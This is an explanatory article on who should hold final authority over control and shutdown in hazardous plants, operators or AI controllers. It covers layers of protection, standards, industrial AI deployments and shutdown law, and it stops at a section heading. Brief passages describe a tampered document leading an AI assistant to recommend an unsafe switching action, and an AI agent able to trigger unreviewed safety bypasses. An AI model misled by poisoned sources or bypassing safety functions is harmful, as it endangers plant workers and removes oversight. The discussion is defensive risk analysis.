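# Operator or AI: who should have the last word over control and shutdown in hazardous plants

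## What runs a hazardous plant, and what can stop it?

Refineries, chemical works and offshore oil platforms hold flammable, toxic or reactive material, often hot and under pressure. Automatic controllers do most of the minute-to-minute work of running them. Operators, the people in the control room and out on the site, supervise the controllers and step in when something looks wrong. If conditions still leave the safe range, separate equipment shuts the process down or limits the damage. Process safety is the discipline of preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases.

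An ordinary controller reads a sensor, compares the reading with a target value, and moves a valve, pump or heater to close the gap, following a rule that an engineer wrote. An AI controller, which a few plants already use, does the same job with a model that learned from data. It may act in ways that the operator did not expect and cannot easily check, so the plant's owner has to decide in advance whether the operator or the AI has the last word, or final authority, when their decisions conflict. Final authority includes both the authority to stop a plant and the separate authority to prevent a stop. An operator who stops a healthy plant loses production and puts the equipment through an unnecessary shutdown, but an operator or program that blocks a necessary shutdown can remove the last defence against an explosion.

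Writers on process safety use "AI" in different senses. Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, counts ordinary control loops, alarms and automatic shutdown systems as AI because they fit a broad definition in the ISO/IEC standards. Wen puts controllers that use machine learning in a separate class and describes them as still being tried out in industry as of 2023. Below, "AI" refers only to learned models, unless a source uses it differently.

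### The layers around one vessel

An oil and gas separator is a simple example of how the parts fit together. A mixture of oil and gas flows into a closed vessel. The gas rises and leaves through a pipe at the top, while the liquid collects at the bottom and drains through an outlet valve into a tank at lower pressure. If the liquid level rises too far, liquid enters the gas line and can wreck a compressor downstream. If it falls too far, high-pressure gas escapes through the liquid outlet into a tank too weak to hold it. Wen and Khan applied their model of human-AI conflict to a two-phase separator of this kind in *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems*.

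**Basic control.** A level sensor, a controller and the outlet valve keep the liquid near its target. The controller adjusts the valve many times a minute, and the operator can overrule it at any time by changing the target or by switching to manual and setting the valve by hand. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the British safety regulator, sets 10⁻⁵ per hour as the lowest failure rate that can be claimed for an ordinary control system. That is about one failure in eleven years of continuous running. At that rate, a site with a hundred such systems would have roughly nine failures a year. Some plants add interlocks, which block particular actions. An interlock might stop both the operator and the controller from opening the inlet valve while the gas outlet is shut, and it releases by itself once the outlet opens.

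**Alarm and operator response.** If the level drifts past a warning limit, an alarm sounds and the operator decides what to do. Nothing overrules the operator at this stage, and the usual worry is that the right action comes late or not at all. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, one in a hundred may be achievable. To claim a failure rate below one in ten, a company must treat the alarm and the operator's response as part of the plant's safety equipment. The alarm should then be independent of the control system, stay on display while active, and have a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, so that the operator is following a rule more than exercising judgement.

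A **safety instrumented system** is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. On the separator, it has its own level sensor and its own shutdown valve in the liquid line. When the level falls below the limit, the system closes that valve, whatever the controller or the operator is doing with the ordinary valve. Engineers call this automatic shutdown a trip. Many plants fit several sensors and trip when a set number of them show that the limit has been crossed. The designers made the decision to trip when they chose the limit, so nobody makes it at the time. HSE advises against trips that reset themselves, so a person normally has to decide when the plant may start again.

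People can still defeat a safety instrumented system by bypassing it, which means switching off a protective function. Bypasses have legitimate uses, such as testing a sensor while the plant runs. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020), a guideline on the two main standards for these systems, lists periodic review of overrides as a routine operating task. The guideline has since reached its sixth revision, which made only minor adjustments, according to Offshore Norge's *Recommended guidelines for the Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511*. Outsiders can also interfere. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, describes Triton, malware that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. It was built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, and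 investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

The **manual shutdown button** lets the operator start a shutdown without waiting for the plant to reach any limit. If the designers wired the button separately from the controller, the controller cannot cancel the shutdown. The international standard for emergency stops on machinery, which Perez quotes, requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the stop override all other functions. Rules for process plants are narrower about who can start a shutdown. US federal law assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". California rewrote its refinery rules after the 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, and employers there must now let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

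**Relief valve.** If gas does break through into the low-pressure tank, a spring-loaded valve on the tank opens at a set pressure and vents it. The force on the spring determines when the valve opens, and nobody in the plant can prevent the venting except by closing an isolating valve in front of the relief valve.

**Containment.** Walls around the tank, known as bunds, hold liquid that has already escaped, and they work without any decision. They limit the consequences of an accident but do not prevent it. By contrast, the offshore standard for process safety systems, Standards Norway's *NS-EN ISO 10418* (2019), covers only protecting the installation against loss of containment.

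Layers further down this list allow less discretion. The operator and the controller can both move the outlet valve, sometimes against each other, but neither controls the relief valve. An AI controller that replaces the ordinary one sits in the innermost layer, where the operator traditionally has the last word, and the trip limits the harm either can do with the outlet valve. Safety engineers rely on this arrangement when they calculate how often an accident will happen.

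### Multiplying the layers

The usual calculation is layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. An analyst starts with an initiating event, such as a failed control loop, and estimates how many times a year it happens. Each protective layer then has a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. The accident happens only if every layer fails, so the analyst multiplies:

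accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

Here PFD₁ to PFDₙ are the probabilities of failure on demand of the n layers. Wen lists typical values of 0.01 for a control loop, 0.01 for a trained person working without stress, and 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm. By these values, the same person is ten times as likely to fail when responding to an alarm as when doing a familiar task calmly.

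Analysts often run the calculation backwards. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes how LOPA starts from a target frequency, works out how much more risk reduction is needed, and converts that into the probability of failure on demand that a safety instrumented system must achieve. Suppose the separator's control loop fails once in ten years, which is close to HSE's limit for ordinary control. Because this failure is the initiating event, the analyst cannot also count the loop as a protective layer. The operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and the relief valve, for illustration, has a failure probability of 0.01. The tank then bursts 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in ten thousand years. To meet a company target of once in a million years, the safety instrumented system must cut that frequency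 by a factor of a hundred, so it may fail no more than one time in a hundred. Where several different events could drain the vessel, the analyst repeats the calculation for each and adds up the results.

Multiplying probabilities like this is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that, to save money, the plant uses one level sensor for the controller, the alarm and the trip, and that half of the loop's failures begin in that sensor. The sensor freezes at a reading slightly above the target. The controller opens the outlet valve to bring the level down, and the real level falls, but neither the alarm nor the trip activates, which leaves only the relief valve. The accident frequency from this cause alone is 0.05 × 0.01 a year, or once in two thousand years, which is five hundred times the target. Engineers call a single fault that defeats two or more safeguards a common-cause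 failure. HSE therefore asks designers to account for every sensor, power supply, cable route and maintenance procedure that a protective system shares with the control system, and it recommends safeguards of different technology, such as relief valves alongside electronics.

An AI controller's effect on the calculation also depends on the independence condition. In the basic control layer, an AI changes the first number, the frequency of initiating events. The better the controller, the fewer demands it places on the layers behind it. HSE already asks designers to consider how an ordinary control system can fail where its failures would increase those demands. An AI that also acted on the alarms or the trip would be a more serious problem, because one bad model could then make several of the numbers wrong at once.

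Wen objects that LOPA treats human intervention crudely, using a single figure for responding to an alarm, and that researchers usually study human error and equipment failure separately. The 0.1 assigned to an operator does not reflect how familiar the situation is, how many other alarms are sounding or how much time is left. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association also warns that meeting the requirement LOPA sets for one shutdown function does not show that the whole installation is safe enough, and that a full quantitative risk assessment is still needed to show this.

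### Why a shutdown is a staged operation

The calculation counts a trip as a success, but the plant must still be shut down safely after it. Closing the separator's liquid outlet protects the tank, but liquid keeps arriving, so the inlet must close too. The flow then backs up towards the wells, which must also be closed. The gas in the vessel remains under pressure, and in a fire someone or something must release it to the flare, the stack where the plant burns off unwanted gas, at a rate the flare can handle. Each step depends on the one before it. Norway's guideline therefore sets separate requirements for process shutdown, which isolates the affected equipment, and emergency shutdown, which isolates much more of the installation.

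Perez's model case of what he calls a sequenced shutdown is the process plant. He contrasts it with an escalator, which anyone can stop with the red button and which is usually safer once stopped. A running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Halting it abruptly may release them and cause a runaway reaction (one that heats itself faster than it can lose heat), an overpressure or a toxic leak. Machinery standards already distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled stop that removes power only at the end. Similarly, when a US court halts work because of imminent danger, its order must exempt the people needed to stop the work "in a safe and orderly manner".

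The separator at least has a safe state, with its valves shut and its pressure released. Designers commonly make the shutdown valves close when they lose power or signal, so equipment failures tend to leave the plant safer. Other processes cannot be made safe at once. In a reactor that produces its own heat, the material already inside keeps reacting after the feed stops. HSE distinguishes passive protective actions, such as isolating equipment or removing power, from active ones that must continue, such as emergency cooling or injecting an inhibitor, a chemical that slows the reaction. Active protection needs electricity, water or compressed air for as long as the danger lasts, so cutting the power to such a reactor could disable the pump that keeps it safe. HSE therefore counts the utilities as part of the protective system and asks for them to be as dependable as the rest of it.

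A false trip, one with no real hazard behind it, therefore adds risk as well as interrupting production, because it puts the plant through a shutdown and a restart. "If in doubt, stop" is usually a sound rule for the separator, but for a reactor that needs continuous cooling, the rule has to specify a prepared shutdown sequence that keeps the cooling on. An AI with the authority to halt a plant should likewise be able to start the prepared sequence, but the power to improvise another is separate and much greater.

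### The case for keeping the operator

*Process safety 4.0* (Arunthavanathan, Sajid and colleagues, 2024), an article by a group centred on Texas A&M University's process safety researchers, argues that AI should work with operators and not replace them, an approach it calls intelligence augmentation. A summary of the article by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, *Enhancing Process Safety in Industry 4.0* (2024), gives the main objections to relying on AI alone. The systems are opaque, they adapt poorly, and disturbances in their inputs can cause errors. They also depend on historical data, so they need training on similar incidents to recognise a dangerous one. Such training is hard to provide because serious accidents are rare and differ from each other.

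These are reasons for caution about AI alone, but they are weaker evidence that combining AI with an operator works better. Texas A&M's *Engineers Explore Intelligence Augmentation To Improve Safety* reports that the researchers expect augmentation to lower incident rates and operating costs, but this is not a measured result. It also lists risks of augmentation, including human error in the feedback given to the AI, biased judgement, and conflict between the AI's decisions and people's. Keeping the operator therefore leaves open the question of who should have the last word, and in one sense creates it, because such conflict cannot arise in a plant with a single decision-maker.

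Where the AI is installed can also cause a problem. Ataei Far writes in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Decision-Making in Process Safety Risk Management*, a short summary of the Texas A&M work, that AI could improve both basic control and safety instrumented systems by automating routine tasks, while people remain essential in emergency response. Each use may be sensible by itself, but if both layers use the same model, or two models trained on the same data, the plant has something very like the shared level sensor.

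### Two "loops" with contradictory meanings

Most discussions of operators and AI use the phrases "human-in-the-loop" and "AI-in-the-loop". The loop is the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. Different authors use each phrase in opposite ways.

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, distinguish two kinds of system by who is in control. In a human-in-the-loop system, the AI makes the decisions and people supply corrections and guidance. For example, a person may flag an unsuitable video, but the recommendation program weighs that feedback and chooses what to show. In an AI-in-the-loop system, the person decides and the AI supports. When a physician prescribes steroids for a knee injury, the AI points out that the patient has diabetes, and the physician decides whether to change the prescription. A useful test is whether the work would exist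 without the AI, as the physician's practice would. The researchers also conclude that the two kinds of system should be evaluated differently. Accuracy may be a fair measure of the video program, but the medical system should be judged by whether its users achieve better results with it than without it.

In *AI-in-the-Loop*, Schöning and Westerkamp (2023) use that phrase in almost the reverse sense. Their AI replaces the person in the main loop and does most of the work, involving the user when its answer is uncertain or it detects a safety-critical situation. In the Texas A&M scheme, as Ataei Far summarises it, this arrangement is "human-on-the-loop". "AI-in-the-loop" there means, as it does for Natarajan and colleagues, that the AI assists while people make the final decisions, and "human-in-the-loop" means that people constantly monitor and influence the AI.

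The confusion extends to control rooms. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a study on a simulated formaldehyde plant in which software monitors the process and suggests an intervention, which the operator carries out. The study calls this human-in-the-loop, although Natarajan and colleagues would call it AI-in-the-loop. Slides by the consultancy PSRG also describe an operator who stays "in the loop" for final decisions while the system offers suggestions, alerts or partial control. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, acknowledges in its slides on control-room research (2024) that there are different types of "humans" in the loop. A manager who hears that a plant has a human in the loop cannot tell from the phrase whether the operator gives the orders or only comments.

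In the rest of the discussion, human-in-the-loop means that the AI acts while a person supervises and may intervene, and AI-in-the-loop means that the person decides while the AI advises. It is safer still to describe an arrangement by whose decision takes effect in a disagreement. Applied to the separator's outlet valve, the possibilities are these:

| Arrangement | Who or what normally sets the valve | Whose decision stands in a disagreement | Names in use |
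|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises | Operator | Operator | AI-in-the-loop (Natarajan and colleagues); human-in-the-loop (*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*) |
| AI acts under supervision | AI controller | Operator, if the intervention comes in time | Human-in-the-loop (Arunthavanathan and colleagues) |
| AI acts and refers doubtful cases | AI controller | Operator in the cases referred, AI controller in the rest | Human-on-the-loop (Arunthavanathan and colleagues); AI-in-the-loop (Schöning and Westerkamp) |
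| AI adjusts within fixed limits | Conventional controller, with small corrections by the AI | Conventional controller, once the AI reaches its limit | A design without a loop name (Schöning and Westerkamp) |
| AI takes human input but decides | AI controller | AI controller | Human-in-the-loop (Natarajan and colleagues) |

Referral is weak because it depends on the AI detecting its own uncertainty, and a frozen sensor may give the model no sign of a fault. Fixed limits avoid this problem because they apply however confident the model is. Schöning and Westerkamp also describe a fall-back design, in which crossing a threshold disables the AI controller and a conventional one takes over. Both designs keep the AI's authority within boundaries that an engineer can inspect, but they give up anything the AI might have done better outside them.

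One plant may use several of these arrangements at once. Natarajan and colleagues point out that their two types are usually nested, with a narrow, well-defined task that suits automation sitting inside a broader activity that needs a person in charge. For example, an AI could hold the separator's level with hardly any supervision on a platform where the operator decides whether to keep producing. The table covers only the ordinary outlet valve. The trip has its own valve and overrides both the operator and the AI controller unless one of them has the power to bypass it. None of the loop terms covers that power, so the plant's owner has to assign it separately.

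## How much authority may an AI have in a plant today?

The best-documented case of an AI moving valves in a working chemical plant is a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan. ENEOS Materials, a maker of synthetic rubber, uses the column to separate butadiene, one of its raw materials, from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Conventional controllers could not both keep the liquid level steady and make good use of waste heat in place of fresh steam, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa, the Japanese company that supplied the AI, sponsored the article, which reports a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials.

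The AI took over both valves in January 2022. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and learns which actions bring the highest reward. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the system. In the announcement, Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which helped develop the algorithm, says the design of the reward is the key to the method because engineers use it to build in their knowledge of the process.

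The companies handed over control in stages. They first trained the model on a simulator built from plant data, and trained it further if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy savings were unclear. For the next six months the AI only recommended valve settings. Operators reviewed the recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted, so they had the last word on every valve change. The AI then controlled the valves directly for 35 days. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and Sakura says the AI has been in use for more than four years.

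Engineers restricted the AI with fixed rules. Plant staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* say it keeps the level within 5% of the target. The existing alarms, interlocks and safety instrumentation remain in place. In Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." Operators have the last word over the AI because they can switch it off and return to the ordinary control system, although they must then go back to adjusting these two valves frequently by hand. The companies have not published the limits on valve movement or a list of the trips, so an outsider cannot tell how far the AI could push the column before something else stopped it.

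### How strong is the evidence from Yokkaichi?

Control Global reports that the 35-day run involved no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. But the absence of takeovers does not show that nobody saw a reason to take over. During the run, one member of the plant's staff received several calls from operators asking if it was OK to stop the AI, which was using the valves in ways they had not thought of. They could stop it themselves but phoned first, perhaps because they were reluctant to end a prominent trial or unsure whether an unfamiliar move was a mistake.

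The run was also too short to say much about rare failures. If failures happen at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This chance falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so a faultless run of T hours rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 3/T:

| Faultless running | Highest failure rate still compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 35 days (840 hours) | One in 280 hours |
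| Four years (about 35,000 hours) | One in 16 months |
| 34 years (about 300,000 hours) | One in 11 years |

The last row gives the highest reliability that HSE lets a company claim for an ordinary control system. Sakura reports no model-related problems in four years. Even if this is right, and even counting the time lost to maintenance, four years is too short to show that the AI is that reliable. Plant staff nevertheless put the reliability of the current model at "100%".

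The four years may not all come from one model either. Yokogawa reported in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a routine shutdown. Its later account describes a new, more stable version that started after the maintenance shutdown in early 2022. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns, but if the model changed, the old version's operating hours are only indirect evidence about the new one.

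Some of the other results are better supported. The trial tested the controller over a full year, with swings of about 40°C in outside temperature. The companies also report a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control, but this counts only the steam formerly used to maintain the liquid level, not the plant's total steam use.

All of these figures come from the companies. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry subsidised the trial, and the two managers who arranged it, one from Yokogawa and one from the plant, had served together on the committee that wrote the ministry's guidelines on the reliability of AI in plant safety. Their committee work suggests that they knew the subject well, but it is no substitute for an independent assessment. The only outside check that Yokogawa cites is a search of public sources by the research firm IoT Analytics, which supports the claim that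 the plant was the first in the world to formally adopt such a controller but does not address safety.

### Larger units

ENEOS Corporation, a separate company in the same group, uses AI on two larger units at its Kawasaki refinery. *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023), a release from Preferred Networks, the Tokyo firm that developed the AI with ENEOS, describes a butadiene extraction unit where the system reads 363 sensors and adjusts nine valves at once. It has run continuously since January 2023, after a first trial of two days in 2021. In January 2024 the companies added the refinery's atmospheric distillation unit, which splits crude oil into fractions. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) lists 930 sensors and 13 valves for that unit and reports that the AI kept it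 stable during a change of crude oil, which disturbs the whole column. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both systems as in regular operation.

The releases compare the AI favourably with manual operation but do not explain what limits apply, how an operator takes over or which trips are independent. These details matter more here than at Yokkaichi, where an operator can watch two valves and judge whether each movement makes sense. With 13 valves moving together, an operator can realistically judge only the results, such as temperatures and product quality, and the AI may have made many moves before a result looks wrong.

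Yokogawa's algorithm has also moved to a much larger site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents, each trained by reinforcement learning, now control acid gas removal there. In this process, liquid amine absorbs carbon dioxide and highly toxic hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. Steam then drives the gases out of the amine so that the plant can reuse it. Yokogawa introduced the agents in three phases and reported initial results in which the plant used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and operators intervened manually far less often. A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement.

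Yokogawa connected the agents to the plant's existing control system to use "the safety functions of the existing plant". The phrase suggests an arrangement like the one at Yokkaichi, but it does not establish that the trips have their own sensors and valves. The announcement also does not cover whether the other agents are safe to leave running if an operator distrusts one and switches it off.

### The Borouge pilot

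The AI controllers in Japan and Saudi Arabia do the work of the basic control layer. A pilot at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi went beyond that layer and gave an AI some of the operator's work of deciding what to do when the process drifts from normal. The petrochemical company Borouge ran the pilot with Honeywell, an American supplier of control systems. Ford (2026), in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, writes for Honeywell that an AI agent there "autonomously identified and corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight". He calls it the furthest step so far, from AI that informs an operator to AI that runs a closed loop.

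Borouge announced in January 2026 that it had completed the proof of concept in a live production environment, following trials in 2025. It said the results indicated the potential for up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and 15% lower operating costs. These figures are projections, and Borouge has not published the measurements behind them. Honeywell (2026) launched the product, Experion Cognition, in June, claiming that it "brings autonomous control rooms into production", although the same release calls the Ruwais demonstration a proof of concept. The Emirates news agency WAM still used that description in November, in *Borouge International accelerates AI, digitalisation deployment* (2026). Borouge has a second project of the same kind with Yokogawa, according to WAM's *Borouge collaborates with Yokogawa on autonomous AI control room* (2025).

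None of the announcements specifies which valves the agent could move, how long it ran without help, what it could not do, or how an operator would take over. Ford himself argues that organisations need explicit rules for what an AI may recommend, what it may carry out, and when people or existing automation take precedence. Publishing those rules for Ruwais would answer most of the open questions about the pilot.

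Honeywell also reports that in several pilots the platform predicted alarm incidents an average of five to ten minutes ahead. That warning could help an operator a great deal, but its value depends on how often the system predicts alarms that never come and how often it misses real ones. Honeywell gives neither figure. An agent that acts on its predictions, as the one at Ruwais apparently did, makes an unnecessary change to the process each time it wrongly predicts an alarm.

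Honeywell expects the product to widen each operator's responsibilities and to let less experienced people run plants. Both changes would weaken the operator's position in a disagreement with the AI, even if the plant's rules give the operator the last word. Operators who have more equipment to supervise and less experience would have less time and knowledge to recognise that the AI is wrong.

What the companies have published about authority in these plants comes to this:

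| Plant | What the AI controls | In use | Published limits | Published means of taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi, butadiene column | 2 valves | Since January 2022, with breaks for maintenance | Fixed rules, with values unpublished; level within 5% of target | Operator stops the AI and returns to ordinary control |
| Kawasaki, butadiene extraction | 9 valves | Since January 2023 | None | None |
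| Kawasaki, crude distillation | 13 valves | Since January 2024 | None | None |
| Fadhili, acid gas removal | Core of the process, through several agents | Announced October 2025 | None | None |
| Ruwais, control room | Responses to abnormal situations | Proof of concept, completed by January 2026 | None | None |

Only one of the five cases can serve as public evidence about how to divide authority, because the public record shows no limits for the other four. Companies may have written limits for those plants and kept them private for commercial or security reasons.

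### Language models in the control room

The controllers in Japan are specialised models that can only set valves. Honeywell's control-room product includes small language models, generative AI, reinforcement learning and older forms of predictive control, according to Control Global's *Honeywell offers virtual angels for your shoulder* (2025). An operator can chat with its assistant and, for example, tell it to reduce a feed rate if a temperature reaches a certain level. The assistant then asks the operator to confirm the action.

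When an operator gives the AI a standing instruction, such as to cut the feed if the temperature reaches its limit, the operator approves the action before anyone has seen the conditions in which it will be taken. The temperature may reach the limit hours later, when another operator is on shift or when cutting the feed has become the wrong thing to do. The arrangement therefore only resembles AI-in-the-loop, in which the person decides. A second confirmation at the moment of action would restore the operator's control but delay the action.

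The announcements about Ruwais do not say whether a language model chose any of the corrective actions there. The pilot is therefore not evidence that a language model can safely control a chemical process, although a plant manager could easily read it that way.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the Australian science agency CSIRO, describes how an AI assistant without any direct control could still cause harm. In its hypothetical example, an electricity company uses an assistant that looks up manuals, incident records and suppliers' notices. An attacker tampers with one of these documents, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. The operator formally has the last word throughout, but is tired, short of time and facing many alarms, and accepts the advice because it seems consistent with procedure. The review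 recommends "bounded deployment", in which the AI has restricted permissions and connections, a person approves important actions, and engineers can reverse what the AI has done. The Yokkaichi controller, with its two valves and fixed rules, is close to this pattern. A general assistant connected to the whole control room would be much harder to confine.

On December 3, 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian equivalent (ASD's ACSC) and partner agencies in several other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The web version of the guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, names two risks that bear directly on plants. A model of the process can drift away from how the real equipment behaves, and AI can lead to safety processes being bypassed.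 AHA (2025), a summary by the American Hospital Association, lists the four principles: understand the risks of AI, assess the business case for it, set up governance and assurance, and build safety and security practices into the systems.

The guidance leaves people responsible for functional safety and advises against using large language models to make safety decisions in these environments. It is not legally binding. It also does not settle which control decisions count as safety decisions in practice. Holding a liquid level is not normally a safety decision, but it becomes one when the vessel is about to run empty, even though the same controller may be moving the same valve.

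### What the safety standards require

IEC 61511, the main international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, requires the ordinary control system to be separate enough from the safety system that a fault in the first cannot compromise the second. A plant may share a sensor or valve between the two systems only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. An AI controller that runs on the ordinary control system falls under the same rules as the controller it replaces.

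Under one of these rules, a company may claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk (a probability of failure on demand of 0.1) from a protective function in its control system, unless it builds that system to the full requirements for safety equipment. This limit is stricter than the typical value of 0.01 that Wen lists for a control loop. So if an AI like the one at Ruwais corrected 99 in 100 abnormal situations, the company's risk assessment could still credit it with stopping only nine in ten. The company could not count the AI as protection against an abnormal situation that the AI itself had caused.

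**Bypasses.** The standard permits a plant to keep running with part of its safety system bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures make up for the lost protection. It also calls for locks or passwords on bypass controls. These requirements assume that a person requests the bypass and other people review the request. An AI agent with the right password could start a bypass that nobody has reviewed. A plant that connects an agent to its control room should therefore check whether any account the agent can use gives access to the safety system.

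IEC 61511 requires a manual way to operate the shutdown valves, such as a push button, that works independently of the safety system's logic, unless the plant's safety specification directs otherwise. The operator can then close the valves even if both the AI and the automatic trip have failed. The exception covers processes that would be dangerous to stop abruptly, such as a reactor that needs continuous cooling.

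The standard therefore restricts preventing a shutdown much more than starting one. Its requirements do not prevent an engineer from letting an AI controller close the feed valve or request a shutdown as an extra precaution. They become an obstacle when the engineer wants to rely on the AI for protection or give it access to the bypasses.

IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, does not rule out using AI in the trip itself, although it is often cited as doing so. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, from level 1, with a probability of failure on demand between 0.1 and 0.01, to level 4, which is a thousand times stricter. In a table of software techniques, the 2010 edition marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended for levels 2 to 4 and makes no recommendation either way for level 1. The entry concerns software that uses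 AI to correct faults, and it predates nearly all of the learned models now in use. A developer may still use a technique marked "not recommended" after justifying the choice to the safety assessor.

The greater obstacle is proving that an AI is safe. Conventional safety software follows written logic that an assessor can trace from each input to each output. A learned model has no such logic, and testing alone takes far too long, as the figures for Yokkaichi show.

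ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, deals with this problem directly. It classifies uses of AI by how closely they touch a safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the separator |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety function while it runs | A model decides when to trip |
| B | Helps engineers develop the safety function | A model proposes the trip limit |
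| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it | An AI controller moves the outlet valve |
| D | Outside, and separated so that it cannot affect it | A model forecasts next month's production |

The examples do not come from the report. Under this scheme, the AI controllers at Yokkaichi and Kawasaki belong at level C, because a bad controller makes the trip act more often, even if the two are not connected. The report also sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first, the second needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is enough for the third. A simple model with few inputs may fit the first or second class, while a large neural network inside a trip could easily fall into the third.

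TR 5469 describes options and contains no requirements, so a plant cannot comply with or violate it. Its committee has been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to include requirements. For now, a company that wants an AI to decide whether to trip has to build most of the safety argument itself.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

In addition to the standards on separating equipment, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice when it behaves abnormally, and resist automation bias, the tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". A separate article requires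 the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

This comes close to giving the operator the last word. But the button in Article 14 stops the AI system, not the plant. If an operator switches off the AI on the separator, liquid keeps flowing in, so a conventional controller or a prepared operator must be ready to take over the outlet valve at once. Stopping the plant safely requires the staged shutdown. Perez criticises the provision for leaving out details such as who may stop the system, when, and what counts as a safe state. He surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume.

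The larger limitation is that Article 14 may not apply to most chemical plants. An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first is through a list of uses, which includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Refineries and chemical works are not on the list. If a gas processing plant like Fadhili were in Europe, whether the list covered it would depend on whether processing gas counts as part of supplying it.

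Even in a listed sector, an AI is covered only if it is a safety component. The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers health and safety, which could describe an AI controller on a pressurised vessel. But the preamble describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it and are not necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. An ordinary controller is necessary for the process to run, so on this reading it would not be covered. An AI that decided when to trip the plant would be much more clearly covered.

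The second route covers AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment under other EU laws, such as those on pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. The Act would probably apply by this route to a company that sold a level-limiting device that used a learned model to protect pressure vessels, whatever industry bought the device, but probably not to a plant that added an AI controller to its existing control system.

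The EU has also postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July moved them to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and August 2, 2028, for products. Until then no plant has to meet Article 14, and many will not have to afterwards. The separate Seveso III directive still requires European plants that hold large quantities of dangerous substances to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, whether or not they use AI.

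### Who may order a shutdown in California

California's refinery rule is much older than the AI Act's requirements and does not mention AI, but it is more precise about who can stop a plant. It requires refinery employers to set up "stop work" procedures that let any employee recommend a partial or complete shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The procedures must also let any employee, including a contractor's, refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious injury.

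The rule separates noticing a danger from deciding what to do about it. A contractor repairing a pump may see a leak before anyone in the control room does, but may not know that closing the nearest valve would raise the pressure somewhere more dangerous. The operator in charge is expected to know this. The weakness is that the operator may reject a worker's recommendation to shut down. The worker can then refuse to work near the leak, but the rule does not let them order the shutdown.

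An AI has no standing under the rule, because it is not an employee. A refinery could still let an AI warn the operator, much as an employee can recommend a shutdown. It could also keep using automatic trips, which the rule does not restrict. Requiring the AI to approve the operator's shutdown, or letting it cancel one, would be hard to reconcile with the rule, because the operator in charge would no longer have the authority that the employer must provide. The rule gives no matching authority to keep a unit running, so an operator who wants to hold off a trip has to rely on the plant's bypass procedures, which require justification in advance.

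## How does a faulty sensor set the operator and the controller against each other?

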